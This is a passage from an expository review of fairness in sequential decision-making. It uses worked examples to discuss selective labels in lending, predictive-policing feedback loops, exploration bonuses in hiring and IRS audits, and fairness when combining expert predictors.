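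Protecting early arrivals would require comparing them with later ones. *Envy-Free Dynamic Pricing Schemes* (2025) considers five periods over which buyers might compare prices, including one in which they compare their own price only with later ones. Prices for identical buyers could then rise but never fall. A bank following the same rule would start with generous loans and cut them as defaults came in. The paper proves that, when the order of buyers is fixed, even getting close to the highest possible revenue is computationally hard. A stricter requirement, that a person's chances should not depend at all on her position in the order, arises in problems with a limited number of places.

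### When conditions get worse

Suppose the bank has learned that 5% of 18-year-olds default and has moved to full loans, and then a recession raises the default rate to 30%. Each loan now loses 0.16 on average, but fairness in hindsight requires the bank to keep making them or leave the market. Gupta and Kamble state that their results do not apply when profits or the measure of similarity change over time. A bank that foresees a recession also has reason to be more cautious from the start, which makes the terms for early applicants even worse.

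Salem and colleagues suggest letting a group's terms fall slightly below their past best, or letting the permitted drop grow with time. If the permitted drop grew by 0.01 a month, a bank that had been making full loans would need 100 months to stop lending. Letting the drop grow would also mean that the passage of time could again justify treating identical people differently, which Gupta and Kamble reject.

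Another way to allow a retreat is to let old decisions expire. Under a sliding-window rule by Heidari and Krause, which Gupta and Kamble describe, similar people must get similar treatment only if they arrive within a fixed number of rounds of each other. Heidari and Krause's algorithm eventually learns the true model with high probability, though they study learning, not profit. Someone must choose the window's length, and the rule can still prevent change. If 18-year-olds with identical records keep arriving within the window, each must get what the last one got, so their loan terms never change. Terms can change only when a kind of applicant is rare, or when small differences between similar people add up over many rounds.

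The research on prices suggests allowing worse terms when costs have demonstrably risen. The bank would then have to prove that default had become more common among that kind of applicant, which is hard with a small sample. Even if the true default rate is still 5%, there is about a 3% chance that ten or more of 100 borrowers will default.

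## Equal error rates when the outcomes of rejected people are never seen

A bank that keeps lending will eventually find out whether a run of defaults was bad luck, but a bank that stops lending will not. Suppose that a repaid loan earns 20% and a default loses the whole loan, so that lending pays only if more than about 83% of borrowers repay. In one group of applicants, 90% would repay. The bank can still shut them out for good:

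1. By chance, two of the first ten borrowers from the group default.
2. The bank estimates the group's repayment rate at 80% and scores its members as too risky.
3. It refuses everyone from the group who applies after that.
4. Refused applicants have no loan to repay, so the bank gets no new outcomes for the group.
5. When the bank next updates its scores, the estimate is still 80%, and it refuses the group again.

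The chance of two or more defaults among the first ten is 26%. The bank can correct mistakes in the other direction. If only 75% of another group would repay, the first ten borrowers may still do well, but the bank then keeps lending to the group and lowers its estimate as later borrowers default. Most lasting mistakes are therefore refusals of people who would have repaid.

Past discrimination, as well as bad luck, can start the loop. Bechavod (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Online Classification*, warns that records of people accepted under an old policy can carry that policy's discrimination into a new one, and gives redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, as an example.

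### Why the accepted applicants look fairly treated

The lender's own records can hide the problem. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 80 in each group would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repay | 72 | 36 |
| Accepted, default | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 8 | 44 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12 | 16 |

The lender sees only the first two rows. In both groups, 10% of borrowers default, so the lender's decisions look equally accurate. But 90% of the people in group A who would repay get a loan, compared with 45% in group B. The false positive rates, which are the shares of would-be defaulters who get a loan, are 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

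A lender cannot check equal opportunity using only the people it accepted. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the acceptance rate among repayers is 100% in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap between groups measured this way is always zero, however large the real gap is.

Testing a new rule on old borrowers is more informative but can also mislead. Suppose that in each group the new rule would accept three-quarters of the known repayers, but only a quarter of the people the lender previously refused who would have repaid. Among known repayers, the acceptance rate is 75% in both groups. Among all repayers, including those refused, it is 70% in group A and 47.5% in group B, because far more of group B's repayers are missing from the records.

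### The predictive-policing loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar loop in which the unseen outcomes are crimes. Predictive-policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The crimes that officers find go into the records, but officers find none in places they do not visit.

The model is an urn containing a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each recorded crime in area B. Each day, the police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

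Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so there is an even chance that one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If area A starts with 20 balls and area B with 10, area A's expected share of patrols stays at two-thirds forever, although it has no more crime than area B.

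Any difference in crime rates eventually sends every patrol to one place. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, and the department ends up patrolling only the second. But if both areas start with equal records, the model's average growth rates imply that the second would hold 90% of the balls only after tens of billions of recorded crimes. Patrols concentrate much faster if old records count for less over time, as they do in real software that trains on a recent window of data.

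Ensign and colleagues used crime records and estimated drug use from Oakland, California, in a simulation where records faded over time. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379. Patrols in proportion to estimated drug crime would have put 56.7% of officers in the first district, but in the urn model that share moved towards 100%.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because reports come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries get equal weight, the first Oakland district receives about 60% of patrols in the long run under the model without fading. That is close to the right share, but it depends on residents in both districts reporting crime at the true rate.

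The proposed fix is to discard some records of discovered crimes. If officers spend 90% of days in area A and 10% in area B, equal crime rates produce nine records from A for every one from B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's makes the two counts equal. Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the filter, but with it they fluctuated a lot around the right values.

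The loop occurs even though the urn always leaves some chance of visiting either area, so random exploration alone does not prevent it. The loop arises because the department counts discoveries without adjusting for how often it searched each area. A lender that divides repayments by loans avoids this error, but still learns nothing about people it never accepts.

More recent simulations suggest that the loop can also arise without predictive software and can harm different groups. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore to compare predictive systems with hot-spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with high recorded crime. Both developed feedback bias. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but their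 bias grew faster, so a longer run could reverse the ranking. In some cases the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods.

### Meeting the constraint in every round

Bechavod and colleagues study a lender that must keep false positive rates nearly equal across groups in the true population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lender must meet this constraint in every round. Applicants are drawn independently from one fixed population.

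The lender can start by accepting everyone. Every would-be defaulter then gets a loan, so the false positive rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero. Refusing everyone would be equally fair, but the lender would learn nothing about who repays. Accepting everyone also produces a sample without selective labels, which the lender needs to judge any other policy.

The algorithm has three stages:

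1. **Explore.** Accept the first T₀ applicants and record who repays.
2. **Screen.** Estimate each candidate policy's gap in false positive rates on this sample. Keep the policies whose estimated gap is at most γ + β, where γ is the tolerance for the benchmark policy and β allows for sampling error.
3. **Learn.** For the remaining rounds, run a contextual bandit algorithm that chooses only among the policies that passed.

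The allowance β accounts for sampling error, which could otherwise eliminate the best policy whose true gap is within γ. With the allowance, that policy very probably remains, and every other remaining policy has a true gap at most slightly above γ.

A policy here can be a lottery over many classification rules, but the algorithm needs to consider only lotteries over two. If we plot each rule as a point, with its error on one axis and its gap between groups on the other, lotteries fill in the area between the points. The lowest error within the permitted gap is therefore either at one of the points or on a line between two of them.

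In the third stage the lender again sees only the outcomes of people it accepts. It can still rank policies by their errors if it uses the kind of adjusted score that Bechavod and Roth use for one-sided feedback, which gives every refusal the same fixed penalty. The algorithm weights each result by the inverse of the probability of the decision that produced it, much like the repair for policing records. To keep these weights from becoming too large, it occasionally accepts or refuses people at random. The probabilities are the same for everyone, so these random decisions cannot widen the gap between groups.

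The later outcomes improve accuracy, but the list of permitted policies comes only from the first stage. If the population changes afterwards, a policy on that list may no longer be fair.

### The price of a smaller gap

A longer exploration phase gives a more accurate estimate of fairness but means more loans to people who will default. Let a be a number between 1/4 and 1/2 that sets the length of this phase. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Bechavod and colleagues prove that

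Regret = O(T^(2a)), with a gap of at most γ + O(T^(−a)) in every round

Regret counts extra wrong decisions compared with the best policy whose gap is at most γ. The amount by which the algorithm may exceed γ is its *fairness slack*. For a million applicants, ignoring constants:

| a | Regret | Regret per applicant | Fairness slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

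Cutting the slack from 3.2 percentage points to 1 therefore multiplies the number of errors by ten. At a = 1/2, the bound on regret is a million, which is no guarantee. At a = 1/3, a much simpler method achieves the same rates. The lender accepts everyone for about T^(2/3) rounds, then picks the most accurate policy that looks fair and never changes it.

The constants matter in practice. If the groups are equal in size and 20% of applicants would default, 1,000 exploratory loans include about 100 defaulters from each group. For a rule that accepts half of these defaulters, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.07, more than twice the slack in the table. After 10,000 loans, the standard error is about 0.02. The algorithm's estimates must also be accurate for every policy it might use, so the bound on slack contains another factor of √ln(N/δ), where N is the number of classification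 rules. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.001, this factor is about 3.7.

Small groups make the problem worse. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a thousand exploratory loans will go to only about four of its defaulters. Bechavod and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that would-be defaulters from each group are a substantial share of all applicants.

Still, no algorithm can improve on the trade-off in general. The proof uses two almost identical populations and two useful classification rules, each wrong about a quarter of the time. A different rule is perfectly fair in each population, and the other rule has a gap of 4s, where s is the permitted slack and the benchmark has no gap. The only other rules are to accept everyone or refuse everyone, and both are wrong half the time.

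A lender that does not know which population it faces can give neither rule a weight above about a quarter, because a quarter of 4s is already all the slack allowed. It must put the remaining weight, about half, on accepting everyone or refusing everyone. Telling the populations apart takes about 1/s² rounds, and the lender loses a constant amount of accuracy in each. With s = T^(−a), the total loss is of order T^(2a), which matches the algorithm's.

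The lower bound describes how regret grows, but the constants in the proof are too small for the bound to be useful for a million loans. The growth is still mild compared with that under δ-fairness, where regret can grow exponentially with the number of features. Group averages are easier to estimate than the relative merit of every pair of candidates, and Bechavod and colleagues assume nothing about how features determine repayment.

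A lender may object more to the exploration phase itself than to the regret. With the 20% return above and a default rate of 20%, 10,000 exploratory loans of one unit each lose about 400 units and leave 2,000 people in default. Using the same method for bail would require courts to release every defendant during the exploration phase, which few would consider.

### Fair odds from unfair rules

The constraint guarantees little, as an example from Bechavod and colleagues shows. A fair coin flip determines whether to accept only women or only men. The first rule has false positive rates of 100% for women and 0% for men, and the second reverses them. Randomizing between them gives both sexes a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 50%, which satisfies the constraint even if the permitted gap is zero.

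It passes because the test is applied before the coin is tossed, but once the coin has landed, every applicant's outcome depends only on sex. A single toss for everyone produces a gap of 100 percentage points between the realised error rates, whereas a separate toss for each of 1,000 would-be defaulters of each sex would probably keep the gap to a few points.

The coin flip is wrong half the time, so an algorithm with low regret would normally replace it with something more accurate, but it can still use less extreme lotteries. Suppose one rule gives loans to 30% of the women who would default and 10% of the men who would default, and another does the opposite. Each rule alone would fail a tolerance of 5 percentage points. An equal lottery between them accepts 20% of each group and passes, although every decision comes from a rule that fails. Ex ante group fairness limits the average advantage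 of one group over another, but it does not ensure that an applicant gets a decision based on her own circumstances.

### Decisions that change later applicants

The algorithm also depends on the population staying the same, but accepting everyone may itself change the population. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulates lending with credit scores from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one point if she repays, falls by one if she defaults, and stays the same if the lender refuses her.

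Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, as in the simulation. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying is a bad risk, but her score would rise by 0.2 points on average with each loan. Refusing her protects the lender but leaves her score unchanged. Someone with a 30% chance would lose 0.4 points on average, so lending to her hurts both her and the lender. Equal acceptance rates today can therefore widen the gap between two groups' scores, and a policy that is fair now may not be fair to later applicants, whose scores it has helped to change.

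To measure fairness without the missing outcomes, the lender can predict them. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of two groups that it refuses, and let e₁ and e₀ be the average amounts by which it overestimates repayment among the people it refused. If fairness means that equal shares of both groups would repay, then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

Suppose 70% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 would repay, a true gap of −10 points. If the lender refuses half of group 1 and overestimates the repayment rate of that half by 20 points, its estimate for the whole group rises to 80%. If its predictions for group 0 are correct, the measured gap is then zero. An algorithm trained to minimise the measured gap may learn to exploit such errors.

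The paper's algorithm is meant to prevent this by penalising both the measured gap and policies that refuse people very different from those it has accepted, since predictions about such people are unreliable. In the lending simulation, its average gap in equal opportunity was 0.03. Four algorithms that did not account for the problem, three of which were designed to be fair using only accepted applicants, had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. The new algorithm made much less money, however. Starting with 1,000 units, it finished with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for the others. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm reached the target gap of 0.05, and the smallest gap was 0.12.

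These guarantees require *overlap*, which means that anyone the lender may now refuse must have had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. With overlap, the lender can use accepted people to estimate its errors about similar people it refused, and so put a limit on the true gap. It cannot identify the gap for kinds of people it has never accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely realistic when the labels come from human decisions, because people whom experts always refuse never enter the data. In the lending simulation, a version of the new algorithm that refused the lowest-ranked applicants outright still had a gap of only 0.05. This result is encouraging, but the test was weak because it used one environment with only ten possible scores.

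### Retraining on accepted applicants

Many lenders use a fixed cutoff, so applicants below it have no chance of a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines this case. *Performative prediction* is prediction in which the model changes the population it is applied to. A model is *stable* if retraining it on the population it has produced gives the same model. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if everyone's outcome is observed and the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model.

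A model retrained only on the outcomes of accepted people can end up as far from the right model as the allowed settings permit, even if the population never changes. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example, every applicant would repay. A feature equals −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%, and the model's score is the feature times a weight that cannot be negative. The lender accepts scores of zero or more. Training on everyone would set the weight to zero, and the lender would accept all applicants. But if the weight starts above zero, the lender accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90%. The model is deliberately crude, but each retraining step uses correct data about real borrowers.

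Valdrighi and colleagues respond by training on the worst case for refused applicants, within limits. Suppose the chance of repaying can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two people's features. If applicants of one kind repay 70% of the time, a refused person one unit away has a chance between 55% and 85%. At two units, the range is 40% to 100%. In a lending simulation, these ranges narrowed as past acceptances accumulated, from a width of 100 percentage points with no information to about 8 on average. The resulting model stayed closer to the stable one than any rival method did.

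The method can bound what refused people would have done, and therefore how far the model is from the stable one. But the limit of 0.15 is an assumption. A lender with a strict cutoff cannot estimate it from accepted applicants alone, because their data do not show how quickly repayment changes below the cutoff. In the simulation, a limit set 50% too high raised the model's distance from the stable one from 0.212 to 0.282. One set 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the guarantee no longer holds when the limit is too low. The prediction loss did not change in either case. The experiments used demographic parity, which needs no repayment data, so they do not show that the method can equalise error rates. A stable model may also be far from the best one.

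### What a regulator could establish from incomplete records

To compare an existing rule with possible replacements, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the *fairness–accuracy frontier* in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without making another of these three measures worse.

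If nobody knows how past decision-makers chose whom to accept, the missing outcomes could be anything. The frontier is then only *partially identified*, meaning that the data narrow down where it could be but do not determine it. It is still possible to prove that an existing rule is off the frontier if outcomes are yes-or-no, accuracy is measured by errors, and fairness is measured by the difference in acceptance rates. The proof fills in the missing outcomes in the existing rule's favour, assuming that of the people whose outcomes are missing, those the rule would refuse default and those it would accept repay. If another rule still does better under this assumption, it does better whatever the missing outcomes really are.

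Leaving fairness aside, suppose the existing rule would refuse 100 similar applicants, but earlier loan officers accepted 60 of them and 54 repaid. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, accepting everyone would be wrong 46 times and refusing everyone 54 times, so accepting everyone must be more accurate. If the officers had accepted only 40, of whom 35 repaid, then in the worst case accepting everyone would be wrong 65 times and refusing everyone 35 times, so the records would not show which choice was more accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that when an existing rule fails their test, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes. But the test requires some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults among every kind of applicant, so it cannot help with kinds of applicants who have always been refused.

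Locating the frontier exactly requires two stronger assumptions. Every kind of applicant must have had some chance of acceptance, and among people with the same recorded features, acceptance must be unrelated to whether they would repay. An analyst can then weight each accepted person by one over their chance of acceptance, so that accepted people also represent similar people who were refused.

Unrecorded information breaks the second assumption. A loan officer may learn something in an interview, or a judge may notice something in court, and not record it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that ignoring such information makes predictions and evaluations misleading. In its example, pretrial release, a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if a judge releases him. If judges detain people for good reasons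 that they do not record, the released defendants will be safer than detained defendants with the same file. Reweighting the released defendants would then make an algorithm that releases more people look safer than it is.

Both assumptions hold by design if the decision-maker accepts people by a lottery in which each person's chance of acceptance depends only on recorded features and is between 0 and 1. Even so, Liu and colleagues' method describes one population at one time, so it cannot predict how a new rule would change the people who apply later.

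## Whether exploration opens access for people the data under-represent

A lottery open to everyone supplies the missing outcomes, but many of its random acceptances go to kinds of people the lender already understands. A lender could instead take chances mainly on applicants it knows little about. These applicants often come from groups that lenders turned away in the past, so exploration might make lending fairer even without a fairness constraint. The lender would accept more people from these groups, discover that many repay, and keep accepting them.

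Exploration can open access only if the lender is most uncertain about the people whom past decisions shut out, and the outcomes it then records show their real creditworthiness.

### Equal estimates, unequal evidence

Suppose a firm can interview one of two applicants, Ana and Beth, and estimates that each has a 10% chance of getting the job if interviewed. It has interviewed 900 people like Ana but only 30 like Beth. The standard error of the estimate is 1 percentage point for Ana and 5.5 points for Beth. A UCB rule might score each of them as

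estimate + 1.96 × standard error

This gives Ana 12.0% and Beth 20.7%, so Beth gets the interview.

Beth's advantage lasts only while the firm has little data on people like her. If it has interviewed 100 of them and hired 5%, their score is 9.3% and the firm goes back to people like Ana. If it has hired 15%, their score is 22.0%, mostly because of their record. The rule favors people the firm has little data on, whatever the reason, and does not account for disadvantage.

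### Why a fixed cutoff can stay too strict

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how a lender that doesn't explore can get stuck with a rule that refuses applicants who would have repaid. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If a cutoff is so strict that every borrower repays, the rule makes no such errors, and the lender never reconsiders the applicants it refuses. If each update has at most a 1% chance of accepting any kind of applicant that the previous rule refused, the chance that the lender still hasn't found the best rule after 20 updates is at least about 80%.

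Other methods extrapolate below the cutoff, but can do so badly. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank using real distributions of credit scores, in a population that was 80% white and 20% Black. The bank needed 70% of its loans to be repaid. It lent above an initial cutoff, fitted a model to the results and used that model from then on. With initial cutoffs of 650 or more, the model's decisions were essentially useless for profit, even with 10,000 sampled scores. They still satisfied demographic parity, so parity alone doesn't show that a lending policy works well.

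The remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance and weight the outcomes to account for that chance. With enough data, the lender can then get as close as it likes to the best rule. One version accepts everyone who scores at least zero, and anyone below zero with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). That probability is about 50% just below zero, 12% at −2 and 2% at −4. Unlike UCB, this rule favours applicants who score just below zero over those the lender has little data on.

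Kilbertus and colleagues also simulated release decisions using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Fixed cutoffs did slightly better at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds the randomised rules had higher average utility, even counting the utility lost to exploring. The randomised rules also had consistently smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants, without any fairness constraint.

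This does not always happen. In one of the two artificial populations that Kilbertus and colleagues tested, the more profitable rule had a larger gap between groups. They also treat recorded rearrests as the truth in the Florida simulation, although they acknowledge that the dataset probably has selective labels of its own.

### Choosing whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses data from 88,666 real job applications to a large American company between 2016 and 2019, for positions in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

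Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the 2016–17 applications, then had each choose interviewees from the 39,947 people who applied later. Each algorithm chose as many people as the recruiters had and updated its model after every 100 applicants. The first used ordinary supervised learning, which ranks people by their estimated chance of being hired. The second was a UCB algorithm that added 1.96 times the bonus

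B(x) = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's features, x̄ is their average, and V summarises how much the features vary in the training data and how many cases the data contain. An applicant with an unusual degree or work history gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the firm interviews similar people.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
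|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Supervised learning with quotas | about 19% | about 10% (estimate) |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |
| UCB without race, ethnicity or gender | about 14% | slightly below 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants. Li and colleagues conclude that the company could have had both more diversity and better hiring. That is true compared with its recruiters, but UCB both predicts better than they do and explores. The comparison with supervised learning isolates exploration, which raised the Black and Hispanic share by 20 percentage points and lowered the estimated hiring rate by 5.

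The quotas made each group's share of interviewees roughly match its share of applicants. Li and colleagues attribute the quotas' poor result to applying them to every 100 applicants as they arrive, which forces the firm to interview people from a group when its current candidates are weak and to pass over others when they are strong. But the choice of Black and Hispanic candidates cannot fully explain the result. Even if the firm had hired none of them, a 32% hiring rate among the other 81% of interviewees would have produced an overall rate of 26%, above the rate estimated for the quotas. Either the quotas also worsened the choice among White and Asian applicants, or the estimate is unreliable.

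### Estimating what the interviews would have shown

Nobody knows how the company would have judged people whom its recruiters never interviewed. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways:

- **Interviewed applicants only.** They ranked the people whom the company did interview, by UCB score and by how closely they resembled the recruiters' usual choices. Among people in the top half of only one ranking, the company hired 16.6% of UCB's choices and 6.3% of those who fitted the recruiters' preferences.
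- **Reweighting.** They used the results of interviewed applicants to estimate those of similar people without interviews. The estimates in the table come from this method. It assumes that recruiters had no important information missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw only the online application and never met the applicants.
- **Lenient and strict recruiters.** The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some people therefore got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, and their results show what happens in borderline cases.

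The last method needs the weakest assumptions about hidden information, but its results for UCB are less impressive. Among borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low scores. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.8% of the high scorers and 6.9% of the low scorers. Given the standard errors, either difference could easily be due to chance. The result for supervised learning is much clearer: Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of its high scorers and 13.9% of its low scorers. The borderline cases therefore give strong evidence that supervised learning can reduce these groups' access, but only weak evidence that an exploration bonus increases it.

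The study also shows more about who gets an interview than about what the firm would learn. If UCB chose 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the algorithm could learn from only those five results. It would stay too uncertain about theatre graduates and keep choosing more of them than it would in a live system, so the 24.3% figure may be too high. Li and colleagues found no evidence that either algorithm learned during the 16 months they studied.

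To test how the algorithms learn, they ran a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose until the company would hire all of them. UCB detected the change much sooner than supervised learning did. When they simulated a fall in quality instead, UCB sharply reduced the number of minority applicants it chose, so a bonus, unlike a quota, does not guarantee a group a lasting share of those chosen.

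### Different kinds of uncertainty in lending

A bonus helps only with uncertainty that more decisions can reduce. Lee and colleagues, whose simulated lender updates its model every quarter, distinguish six kinds of uncertainty:

- *Desired-state uncertainty* is about which existing inequalities the lender ought to correct.
- *Representation uncertainty* is about how far the lender's data differ from the population.
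- *Measurement uncertainty* is about how well the recorded features capture what they are meant to capture.
- *Model uncertainty* is about how far the lender's model is from the best one.
- *Prediction uncertainty* is about how reliable the estimate for a particular applicant is.
- *Feedback uncertainty* is about what refused applicants would have done.

Lending to people the data under-represent can fill gaps in the data and improve predictions. However, it cannot settle which inequalities are unjust, and it may not reveal that a feature describes one group inaccurately.

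Lee and colleagues simulated applicants, so they knew whether each one would have repaid, and varied the type and amount of bias. They compared a lender that never explores with three that do. One explores at random among borderline applicants, another favours borderline applicants who are more likely to repay, and the third chooses from applicants whose confidence interval includes the cutoff. All of them start with a quarter in which everyone's outcome is known, an advantage that a lender with a history of exclusion would not have.

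In the main experiments, all four lenders performed similarly. The appendix covers a wider range of biases, and there favouring likely repayers and using confidence intervals both tended to produce smaller gaps in acceptance rates than not exploring. Favouring likely repayers was also the most profitable method in nearly every condition. The simulations therefore modestly support exploration, but they give little reason to think that targeting uncertainty works better than simpler methods.

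The most striking improvement came from a fifth method, *counterfactual utility*, which also assigns a value to refusals. It considerably narrowed the gaps when the recorded repayments were biased against one group. But this is poor evidence for exploration, because the method has no separate exploration step. Its training formula also counts the predicted profit from refused applicants as if the lender had lent to them. With decisions held fixed, the model can improve its score just by predicting more profit from the people it refuses. This contradicts the paper's definition of utility, in which refusing someone who would repay counts as a loss.

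The results on profit also conflict. The main text reports that counterfactual utility loses little or no profit, but the appendix ranks it as consistently the least profitable method. Counterfactual utility also had the worst fairness results when a biased proxy replaced income. It is unclear which group the bias disadvantages, because the text calls group 0 the disadvantaged minority but the equations put group 1 at a disadvantage.

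### When the least familiar people are not disadvantaged

In the hiring study, removing race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB algorithm's inputs raised the Asian share of interviewees from 43% to 63%, although Asian applicants were already the largest group. When the algorithm used race, Asian applicants received smaller exploration bonuses because being Asian was common. Without race, their less common education and work histories made them look more unusual.

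Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested rules for selecting tax returns to audit, using data from the US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) research audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS chooses about 15,000 returns a year for these audits by stratified random sampling. The researchers treated the audited returns as the whole population, so they knew the audit result for every return a rule might choose.

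A UCB-style rule audited more high earners than other rules did, because the model's errors were larger for them, but it did not bring in more revenue. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment worked well for revenue but gave badly biased estimates of underpayment across the population. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced that bias.

Being selected for an audit is also a burden. If the IRS knew least about poor self-employed people, the same exploration bonus would lead it to audit more of them.

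The IRS has gone beyond retrospective tests and is piloting AI to choose returns for its research audits, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The live pilot does not yet show whether such a system treats groups more fairly. In May 2025, IRS officials said they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities. The evaluation plan was also incomplete, and the measures GAO mentions concern audits that find nothing and the amount of tax recovered. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that staff cuts have left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop its AI tools.

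Exploration can correct a risk score only if someone updates it. In a separate IRS program for selecting audits, GAO found risk scores that dated from 2001 and varied by sex. IRS research also lists outdated models as a possible cause of racial disparities in audits, according to FedScoop.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Exploration can find people whom the data underrate only if the new outcomes are more accurate than the old estimates. Suppose 12% of people like Beth would do the job well, compared with 10% of people like Ana. If biased interviewers reject a third of the people like Beth who should pass, the firm hires only 8% of those it interviews from this group. After 1,000 interviews, the UCB score for people like Beth is 9.7%, below the 12.0% for people like Ana. Exploration has made the firm more confident in its mistaken belief that people like Beth are less likely to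 do the job well, and it stops interviewing them.

Li and colleagues measure quality by whether the company hired someone, so their results depend on the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only 180 of the workers hired. Among them, those with higher UCB scores were not clearly more likely to get a top rating, although they were more likely to be promoted. This sample is too small and selected to rule out bias in the interviews.

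### When acceptance can do harm

An applicant who is interviewed and rejected loses some time, but one who defaults on a loan is left with debt and a damaged credit record. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 exploratory loans to people with little credit history and 75% repay. The lender has given 750 people access to credit, but the other 250 have defaulted. If we only count acceptances, we treat all 1,000 as beneficiaries. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that standard bandit models also leave out any effect of those defaults on how risky later applicants look.

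## Group fairness when people arrive in an arbitrary order

Borrowers who default become riskier applicants later, and a recession can make people who never borrowed riskier too. In either case, applicants are no longer independent draws from one fixed population. A lender that doesn't assume they are can still aim to make about as few errors as the best available rule would have made on the same applicants. Whether it can also treat groups equally depends heavily on the definition of equal treatment.

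### Combining predictors

The standard model is *prediction with expert advice*. A lender has d predictors, such as credit scores from different vendors, and follows one of them in each round. It has full feedback, so it learns afterwards which predictors were right. The classic algorithm is *multiplicative weights*:

1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow a predictor chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
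3. Multiply the weight of every predictor that was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

If η = 0.1, two predictors that have made two and six errors have weights of 0.81 and 0.53, so the lender follows the better one 60% of the time. Once they have made 20 and 60 errors, the lender follows the better one more than 98% of the time. With a suitable η, regret over T applicants and d predictors grows no faster than √(T ln d), whatever order the applicants arrive in. For 10,000 applicants and ten predictors, that is about 150 extra errors, ignoring constants.

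### Fair predictors can combine unfairly

*On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* calls a predictor *fair in isolation* if its error rate is the same in every group. A learner is *fair in composition* if its expected error rates stay nearly equal across groups when all its predictors are fair in isolation. Fairness in composition is easy to achieve with a fixed population, because the learner soon finds the best predictor and then follows it. The paper's first theorem shows that a change in who arrives can make fairness in composition impossible.

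Take 8,000 applicants, half from each group. In each group, 2,000 people would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 arrivals | 1,000 would repay, 1,000 would default | 2,000 would default |
| Last 4,000 arrivals | 1,000 would repay, 1,000 would default | 2,000 would repay |

The lender has two predictors. The *refuser* turns everyone down. The *scorer* is wrong 25% of the time, whatever the applicant's group and whether or not she would repay. The false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. In every group, it is 100% for the refuser and 25% for the scorer.

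In the first half, each predictor makes 1,000 errors. The proof breaks this tie by making the scorer wrong slightly more than 25% of the time, so a lender with low regret must follow the refuser almost throughout. If the lender used the scorer often and everyone in the second half turned out to be a defaulter, the refuser would make no further errors and the lender could never make up for its extra ones.

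In the second half, the refuser makes 3,000 errors and the scorer makes 1,000. The lender must switch to the scorer quickly, because the scorer will finish with only 2,000 errors in total and the lender has already made 1,000.

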